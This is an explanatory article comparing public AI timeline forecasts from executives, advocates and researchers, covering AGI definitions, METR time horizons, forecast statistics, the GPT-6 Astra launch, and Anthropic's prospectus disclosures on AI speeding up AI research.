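# Public AI timelines: how executives, advocates and researchers differ

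## What a stated AI timeline is, and who states one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Public forecasts in late 2026 differ by decades. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September that he personally believed his company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). In October, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). The median expert on a standing panel gave 2050 for a demanding version of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

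Executives, advocates and researchers disagree about AI timelines, but probably by less than their dates suggest. A complete timeline names an event and gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. A headline date reduces these probabilities to a single year, and there are several reasonable ways to do that. Before comparing two dates, it therefore helps to know which event each speaker means and how they chose the year.

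### The event

OpenAI's charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to a short history of the term by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. The history also includes a 1997 definition, from writing on international security, that required the machines to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's wording leaves a lot open, including which work counts and how much of it is "most". Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the September briefing (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

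Surveys need a more precise definition. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) polled 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023. They asked many of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks that inherently favor a human, such as sitting on a jury. A smaller group answered a question about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The even-odds year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, even though the two sound like nearly the same event, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

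Surveys also define HLMI differently. The 2047 figure is based on a definition that covers every task. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the label for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that can work on its own at about the level of Nobel laureates in many fields. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because this milestone is defined by a company's choice about a single occupation, AI could reach it and still be unable to do other jobs, such as wiring a house.

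The panel behind the 2050 figure uses a longer definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Someone using this definition will name a later year than someone using the one in OpenAI's charter, even if they agree completely about the technology.

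A timeline also depends on which stage of an event it refers to. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish three stages. First, a system with some ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, people use that ability widely in products and workflows. Finally, it has measurable effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics. The gaps between stages can be long or short. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs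 until 2045" may both be right.

Brockman's claim is about the first stage. The panel's AGI has to be commercially available, which puts it at least at the edge of the second. Full automation of labor is harder to place. Sarma and colleagues describe it as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which puts it in the first stage. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents considered adoption anyway, which might explain part of the 69-year gap.

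Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma et al. note that even colleagues with similar training and the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

### Time horizons

Several forecasters tie their dates to METR's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Fox explains the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers record how long human experts take on tasks that last from a few seconds to several hours or more, then estimate how the model's chance of success changes with that human time. The horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance equals the chosen rate.

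The estimate in the middle step is a logistic curve with two parameters. With t for the human time, it has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/b), so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Both figures come off the same fitted curve, and this has an odd consequence that METR (2026) acknowledges. When a model gets better at the very long tasks it mostly fails, its 80% horizon can go down, because the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the new successes.

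In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, based on how long it takes people, and that a model may take more or less time. The figure therefore does not mean that Mythos could work alone for three hours. The human times are probably too long, because the people METR timed knew less about each task than a professional would in their own job.

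The AI Futures Project uses METR's horizon measurements to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. It also has to judge how long a horizon such a system would need and how quickly horizons will grow. A different judgment on either would change the forecast date.

### One belief, four dates

Suppose someone assigns a probability to an event happening in each year. Their 10th percentile is the year by which they think the event has a 10% chance of having happened, and their median is the year by which that chance reaches 50%. The mode is the most likely year, and the mean is the average of all the possible arrival dates, weighted by probability.

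The median, mode and mean of a timeline differ because the curve is lopsided, with a long tail on the right. AGI cannot arrive before today (if it is not already here) but could arrive very late. The AI Futures Project gave another reason for the tail in reply to a reader. It expects growth in computing power and human research labor to slow over time, which spreads the later possibilities over more years.

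Take an invented forecaster who, in January 2027, believes that the wait for AGI is lognormal with a median of 9 years and a log standard deviation of 0.9. "Lognormal" means that the natural logarithm of the wait follows an ordinary bell curve. The 0.9 means there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the wait falls between 3.7 and 22 years, which is 9 divided and multiplied by e^0.9, or about 2.46. Write m for the median and s for the log standard deviation:

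| Number reported | Formula | Wait in years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | m × e^(−1.2816 × s) | 2.8 | late 2029 |
| Mode | m × e^(−s²) | 4.0 | 2031 |
| Median | m | 9.0 | 2036 |
| Mean | m × e^(s²/2) | 13.5 | 2040 |

(The 1.2816 is how many standard deviations below the middle of a bell curve one has to go to cut off the lowest tenth.)

All four dates are honest reports of the same belief. A forecaster who says "We could have AGI in 2029" is giving the 10th percentile. The same forecaster can say "The likeliest year is 2031" while giving that year only about a 7% chance. "On average I expect it in 2040" gives the mean, though the forecaster thinks AGI is twice as likely to come before 2040 as later.

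Real forecasts have the same flexibility. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a gamma distribution (which also has a long right tail) to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a journalist could accurately base a story on either year.

A median can also be conditional. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The 2050 figure is the median year assuming that happens, so the median without that assumption is later.

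A single year also doesn't show how unsure the person is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which reports earlier results from the same panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) traced about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Who states timelines

Executives lead the companies that build AI or sell the hardware for it. They see models before release, and they also have products to sell and money to raise. Advocates campaign for a policy on AI. Many of them argue that powerful AI is close and that governments should act now, but people who campaign on the view that such claims are hype are advocates too. Researchers do the technical work, in universities or companies, and most of them give a date only when surveyed.

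Professional forecasters make a useful fourth point of comparison. Some are superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions, and that record is something the other groups mostly lack. Whether skill at predicting next year's elections carries over to a technology without precedent is another matter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what each group predicts, offers the discouraging summary that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses". (80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organization that encourages people to work on risks from AI, so it has a position of its own.)

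The groups overlap a good deal. Hassabis, for example, is a Nobel laureate in chemistry who co-founded an AI company. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of his October forecast, calls him the head of Google DeepMind in the headline and "the scientist" in the text. Some researchers also campaign. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning about the dangers of advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. The AI Futures Project builds quantitative forecasting models and also publishes policy proposals. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes industry leaders, scientists, economists and policy researchers.

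For this reason, it is better to classify statements than people. When Hassabis talks to a newspaper about his company's goal, he is speaking as an executive, even if he has other roles. If he answered an anonymous survey the following week, his answer would count as a researcher's.

### The date believed and the date stated

A stated timeline is the date a person gives in public, which may differ from the date they privately expect even if they aren't lying. The speaker chooses the event and the number, so someone who wants to stress urgency can give the date by which they see a 10% chance of a modest milestone. Headlines may omit hedges the speaker made in the interview. An executive may be relying on results from an unreleased model that the company wants to keep secret. A near date can help to raise capital, recruit staff or support a call for regulation, while a distant one can support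 a call to wait. Concern for reputation can favor either a near or a distant date, depending on whether the speaker's colleagues find short timelines embarrassing or long ones naive. Sometimes the quotation is old and the speaker has changed their mind.

At his September briefing, Brockman made several different statements, any of which a reporter could have printed as OpenAI's timeline. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, he said only "I think it might be about this model", and he left users to decide whether it qualified, according to Fried. Siegler quotes him as calling it "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

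Outsiders can check whether a speaker gives the same date to investors, regulators and the press, and whether the speaker's spending fits that date, but they cannot observe which date the speaker believes.

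## What company executives have said

Outsiders can also compare the dates an executive has given over the years to see whether they have moved earlier or later. This is hard because the same person often gives a date for a different event each time.

### Sam Altman

In January 2025, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg that someone would probably develop AGI during the presidential term about to start, which means before January 2029. In a blog post the same month, he wrote that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. The traditional understanding was fairly loose. Futurism pointed out that Altman had once described AGI as "magic intelligence in the sky". When rumors spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman told followers to lower their expectations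 and said the company had not built it.

Fortune also quotes Altman's phrase "superintelligence in a few thousand days", from an essay of September 2024. Two to three thousand days from then is early 2030 to late 2032. In an interview a year later, covered by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), Altman said he would be surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Pocket calculators already do things that people cannot, so the forecast depends on what "extraordinarily capable" means.

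In October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, presented the company's first official timeline for AI research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. They aimed for an AI "research intern" in 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman offered this as a goal, not a forecast. He preferred to define that milestone "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

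Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and said AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". The techyes article *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reproduces both remarks.

The nearest date is Altman's. In August 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), a feature for TIME, reported that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A Chinese account, 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), gives the same date. The summary above a Russian translation of the feature, ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), adds that OpenAI considered itself 80% of the way there. That figure describes progress, not probability, and doesn't indicate how long the remaining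 20% will take. In the translated text, Altman predicts that Astra, then unreleased, will be the first model to really invent something new, and describes this as a step toward AGI.

Within days, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since someone can think a word is useless and still know when they would be willing to use it. But a forecast of when Altman will call something AGI is partly a forecast of how he will use the term.

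### Dario Amodei

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been predicting the same event for longer than Altman has. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) adds detail to the Nobel-laureate standard for powerful AI. Such a system can use a computer the way a remote worker does, spend days or weeks on a task without help, and run as millions of copies at once. Amodei thought it could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer.

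At Davos in January 2025, Amodei spoke of 2026 or 2027 for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. A TIME article from the same month, archived by Longterm Wiki, reported that both Amodei and Elon Musk had said AI could surpass humans by 2026. In January 2026 Amodei published a second long essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", in which he repeated his definition of powerful AI and said it could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. When a moderator at Davos that month asked whether he stood by 2026 or 2027, he replied that he did not expect the date to be far off.

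Amodei gave his most complete forecast a few weeks later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He put the chance of powerful AI within ten years at about 90%, and said he had a hunch, held at roughly even odds, that it would arrive in one to three years. Together, these estimates imply about a 50% chance that it arrives before early 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2036. Headlines usually quote the near end of this range, "one to two years".

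### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis is the easiest of the group to follow because his definition of AGI hardly changes. He defines it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). That is a higher bar than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" because it includes abilities that nobody pays for.

Hassabis's estimates of when AGI will arrive have moved both later and sooner, though they are usually described as shrinking steadily from five to ten years, to three to five, to two to three. In January 2025 he told a podcast that AGI was probably three to five years away, and in March 2025 he told reporters five to ten. At Davos in January 2026 he stood by a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Later in 2026 he put it at three to five years again, then at about 2030 in June, and then at two to three years in an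 October interview with the Wall Street Journal. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said.

Some of that last cut only reflects the passage of time. The midpoint of Hassabis's estimate fell by a year and a half, from four years ("three to five years") to two and a half ("two to three"). Hunt dates the longer estimate to "earlier this year". If Hassabis gave it in January, more than nine months had passed by the October interview, which accounts for about half of the drop. The rest, about nine months, is a real change of view. Hunt also observes that Hassabis has not said which technical progress prompted it.

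### Jensen Huang

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models. At Stanford in March 2024, he said that when AGI would arrive depended on how it was defined. If it meant doing well on any test that people take, he guessed that it would arrive in five years, or 2029.

On an earnings call in late August 2026, Huang said that "for many tasks" the industry could claim to have already achieved AGI. According to 新智元, he also thought there was little to argue about because the industry had not agreed on what intelligence is or how to measure it. Twelve days later, after Astra's release, he wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He left out the qualifier "for many tasks" and did not cite a new measure to support the broader claim.

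He also predicted on the call that Nvidia might soon need only about 40,000 human employees, working with 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones. Anyone can check the human headcount, but the digital count depends on what counts as an employee when a company can start and stop copies of a program at will.

### The "AGI era" launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026, after Greg Brockman had briefed reporters. He guessed that people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created would settle on "about this time". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) relays a blunter version from the Washington Post, "I think we're there". Brockman closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which became the headline.

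When pressed on whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman fell back on the "spiritual concept" described above. Altman had also used the word "spiritual" when he retracted the claim he had made to Forbes.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. He had just praised Alan Turing for getting around the same difficulty in 1950. Turing thought "intelligent" was too vague to argue about, so he proposed a test in which a person talks to a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which.

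The closest thing to such a test at the launch was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI agent plays an unfamiliar game without being told the rules or the goal. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to work them out by pressing keys. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9%, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported 98.6% on launch day. OpenAI's page describes the model as practically level with people on this benchmark.

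Franzen explains that the score is hard to compare with others because OpenAI ran Astra inside its own harness (the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions), and other companies' models may have run in different ones. In August, Nvidia changed only the harness around Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, adding a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steers the agent away when it starts going in circles. The score rose from 30.16% to 100%, according to 新智元. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objected that Nvidia had earned its 100% on the public demonstration games, which is not the same as 100% on the benchmark.

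The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested Astra and called it meaningful progress, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the benchmark covers only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He predicted that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, and promised to eat his hat if it didn't.

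A single failure at something children find easy rules Astra out as AGI under Hassabis's definition, which requires the full range of human cognition. The objection is weak under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires only that a system outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could do that while failing at plenty of things children find easy.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made the more basic complaint that AGI has no stable definition. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans or smarter at what. She therefore did not think Astra was AGI on the public evidence. If she is right, Brockman's claim was too vague to be false, and more benchmark results would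 not help settle it.

OpenAI maintains a benchmark called GDPval, which measures performance on economically valuable real-world work and so comes much closer to what the company's charter describes than a set of puzzle games does. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left GDPval out. OpenAI's president therefore announced an AGI era without a result from this test, though the omission does not mean that Astra scored badly.

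Siegler found the declaration flippant and thought it might matter far more that, according to the same briefing, earlier OpenAI models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training.

### Do the dates recede?

An old joke about ambitious technologies is that they are always the same number of years away. To test whether it applies here, take two statements by one person, work out the target date each implies, and calculate

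r = (later target − earlier target) / (time between the statements)

If r is 1, the predicted date moves one year later for every year that passes, and the joke is fair. If r is 0, the date has not changed, and if r is negative, it has moved earlier. The table uses the middle of any range the speaker gave.

| Speaker | Earlier statement | Target | Later statement | Target | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
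| Amodei | Oct 2024: as early as 2026 | mid-2026 | Jan 2026: as little as 1–2 years | mid-2027 | +0.8 |
| Hassabis | Jan 2025: 3–5 years | early 2029 | Oct 2026: 2–3 years | spring 2029 | +0.1 |
| Hassabis | Mar 2025: 5–10 years | autumn 2032 | Oct 2026: 2–3 years | spring 2029 | −2.1 |
| Altman | Jan 2025: this presidential term | Jan 2029 at the latest | Aug 2026: by the end of 2026 | end of 2026 | −1.3 |
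| Huang | Mar 2024: 5 years | Mar 2029 | Sept 2026: has arrived | Sept 2026 | −1.0 |

Brockman has no row, because a single claim of arrival makes no sequence.

Only Amodei's date has moved back at roughly the rate in the joke that AI is always the same number of years away. This counts less against him than it may seem to, because both of his statements give the earliest plausible date. An earliest date of 2025, for example, has to change once 2026 begins without powerful AI.

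Every percentile of a forecast should drift later as long as the event hasn't happened, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Let F(t) be the original probability that the event happens by time t. If it hasn't happened by time s, the new median is the t at which F(t) = (1 + F(s)) / 2. F(s) grows as s does, so the median keeps moving later. The invented forecaster from the previous section, whose median in January 2027 was January 2036, would have a median of early 2039 if AGI had still not arrived by January 2032. That gives an r of about 0.6, even though the forecaster has been perfectly consistent.

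Moving a predicted date later is weak evidence that someone is a bad forecaster. If the date stays the same, the speaker has either seen faster progress than they expected or lowered their standard for what counts as meeting the prediction. Moving the date earlier is stronger evidence of the same.

Altman's and Huang's standards for AGI changed between statements, which is a serious worry when comparing their forecasts. Altman first referred to AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and later to whatever he would call AGI. Huang's first standard was passing every human test, but his last statement gave no test. Their negative numbers could reflect real progress, a looser standard, or both. There has been a great deal of progress, but we can't tell from their statements how much of the change it explains.

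Hassabis has the most consistent definition, which should make his rows the most informative, but the trend in his dates depends on the starting point. His target has barely moved in 21 months if measured from January 2025, but has come forward by more than three years if measured from March. The date he gave in March was three and a half years later than the one he gave in January, and AI's actual arrival was not delayed that much in two months. More likely, these are rough answers to questions asked live, and they ordinarily vary by more than most of the changes that get reported as news. A longer series than any of these would be needed to say with confidence that an executive's date is moving.

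### Later dates and refusals

Some executives have been more cautious. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded to Altman's claim to "basically have built AGI" by saying that AI was not "anywhere close" to it, according to AivoraAI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. His caution is notable because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. He gave no date for AGI. On a podcast a year earlier, he had dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones and proposed a different benchmark, a world economy growing by 10% a year. That test is very demanding and measures AI's effects more than its abilities, but statistical agencies would decide whether it had been met.

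Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave a longer range in December 2024. He said that AGI was plausible within five to seven years but might take ten, and that the uncertainty was too great for categorical declarations. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level within 12 to 18 months. The second forecast is not cautious, but it concerns a different event, so the two can't be compared directly.

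### What the statements leave out

Very few of these statements include a probability. The clear exceptions are Amodei's podcast answer and Hassabis's estimate of even odds by the end of the decade, both given in long conversations. In shorter remarks, executives use phrases like "could", "probably" and "I'd be surprised" instead of a number, and listeners may interpret these as anything from 10% to 90%.

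Executives also usually don't name an event that would show their forecast had come true, or they name one that only they can recognize. Hassabis's definition is clear enough to debate, but he has not named a test that a system would have to pass.

The executives' statements also differ in how easily they could be proved wrong. "As early as 2026, though it could take much longer" is consistent with any outcome. Brockman's claim about hindsight depends on what people will say in a couple of years, and they may still disagree then. The March 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher comes closest to being publicly testable, since it names a month and a job. But Altman said that OpenAI would define the milestone, so unless the company publishes its definition well before March 2028, it will be judging by its own standard whether it met the goal.

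## What companies put in filings, contracts and submissions to government

Companies also write about AI progress in documents that lawyers check before release. A false statement in a share prospectus can bring a lawsuit, a much greater risk than a speaker takes with a wrong remark on a podcast. Filings also come in dated versions, so a reader can see what the company changed and when. These documents mostly contain fewer predicted dates than interviews do, and American securities law explains a good part of that.

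### What the law punishes

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public for the first time files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in it without proving intent to deceive. Directors and the underwriting banks can be liable too, unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care. SEC staff comment on drafts, but the agency doesn't vouch for the final version. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

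The law holds companies to a lower standard for forecasts than for statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it didn't really hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would want.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies already on the stock market further protection, a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. It applies if the company labels the statement as a forecast and attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbor protects statements like Jensen Huang's prediction, on Nvidia's August earnings call, that the company might soon need only about 40,000 human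 employees. It doesn't cover his claim that the industry had already achieved AGI for many tasks, because that claim describes the present.

Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor for forward-looking statements. A company about to go public therefore takes on legal risk if it prints a date for powerful AI, and it can describe its products without one. The absence of a date from a prospectus is weak evidence about whether the company's leaders have one in mind.

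The law also restricts what executives can say around a share offering. Before the offering's registration takes effect, a company may make written offers only through a prospectus that meets the SEC's requirements, with some regulated exceptions, and the SEC may treat an interview that raises interest in the shares as an offer. An SEC rule lets unlisted companies keep publishing ordinary factual business information during this time, but the rule doesn't cover forecasts. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google reprinted the interview in its prospectus. An executive who stops giving AGI dates in the months around an offering may simply be following legal advice.

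Submissions to government carry much less risk. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong isn't a lie.

### Anthropic's submission and its prospectus

In its March 2025 comments for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. This was firmer than Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, which gave 2026 only as an early possibility. Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls on chips and much more electricity for data centers. Both requests sound more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away.

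Nineteen months later, Anthropic filed its S-1. In its risk factors, it told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Because this statement describes the present, Anthropic is liable if it is false.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would build and train their own successors. By this account, Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company had used the same phrase on its website in June, in *When AI builds itself*. The timeline there dates the stages of AI development at the company from 2021 to "Today" and puts closing the loop at "20XX?".

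Anthropic gave the White House a window of a few months for powerful AI. It told investors that its strategy depends on AI improving AI, but did not say when that would happen. The legal rules could produce this difference even if nobody at the company had changed their mind.

### Three versions of a paragraph

The most useful statements about timing in the S-1 concern a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling (extra staff or computing power don't count), and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further if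 it continues.

Anthropic's public position on the doubling changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | S-1 | The company might notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
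| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

The determination of 10 November is based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. This is compatible with the previous day's system card, which covers a single model. Zinner gives a good reason for allowing a company to act on expectation. Benchmark results appear only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waits for them will recognize an acceleration late. But Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

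The edits are informative because American courts have found that warning investors that something *may* happen can be misleading if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a suit against Alphabet proceed partly because the company had described security failures as a possibility after finding one in its own social network. A lawyer with that case in mind would want "may not identify" changed as soon as the company knew it had missed an acceleration, and "may imminently meet" changed once it had decided the threshold was met. Nothing comparable forces an executive to update an interview. The SEC publishes its staff's comments some weeks after an offering, and these may show whether the staff asked for the edits.

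According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to being able to replace the company's researchers. AI at a Nobel laureate's level would presumably be close to being able to do their jobs, though it might cost too much. So less than two months before the start of 2027, Anthropic's newest released model was well short of what the company had predicted in its 2025 submission to the White House.

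### METR's assessment

Outsiders can rarely check a claim like Anthropic's, but METR had the chance. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

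METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

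METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

METR discloses in the public version of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know where evidence is missing. The redacted material includes Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which readers would need to judge the determination of 10 November.

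METR also compared the public version of the August risk report with a private one, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. Anthropic's private estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

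Anthropic's public document made progress look slower than its private one did, although people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the pace of progress. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but it determined which side of the threshold Anthropic appeared to be on.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

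### From a speed-up to a date

Turning a speed-up into a date also requires an estimate of how long the milestone would take at the old pace. If it would take eight more years, it would take 4.2 years at METR's 1.9 times that pace and 5.7 years at 1.4 times. The full range of 1.1 to 2.9 times gives 7.3 to 2.8 years. These figures assume that the new pace holds steady.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it probably won't. (Cotra works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the redacted evidence.) Her argument begins with how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If a share s of past progress came from algorithms, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor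 of

1 + 1/s

The required speed-up in algorithmic progress is 3 times if algorithms supplied half of the progress, and 2.5 times if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 times because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

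Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but METR's review of the February report warned that people are bad at estimating such gains in surveys.

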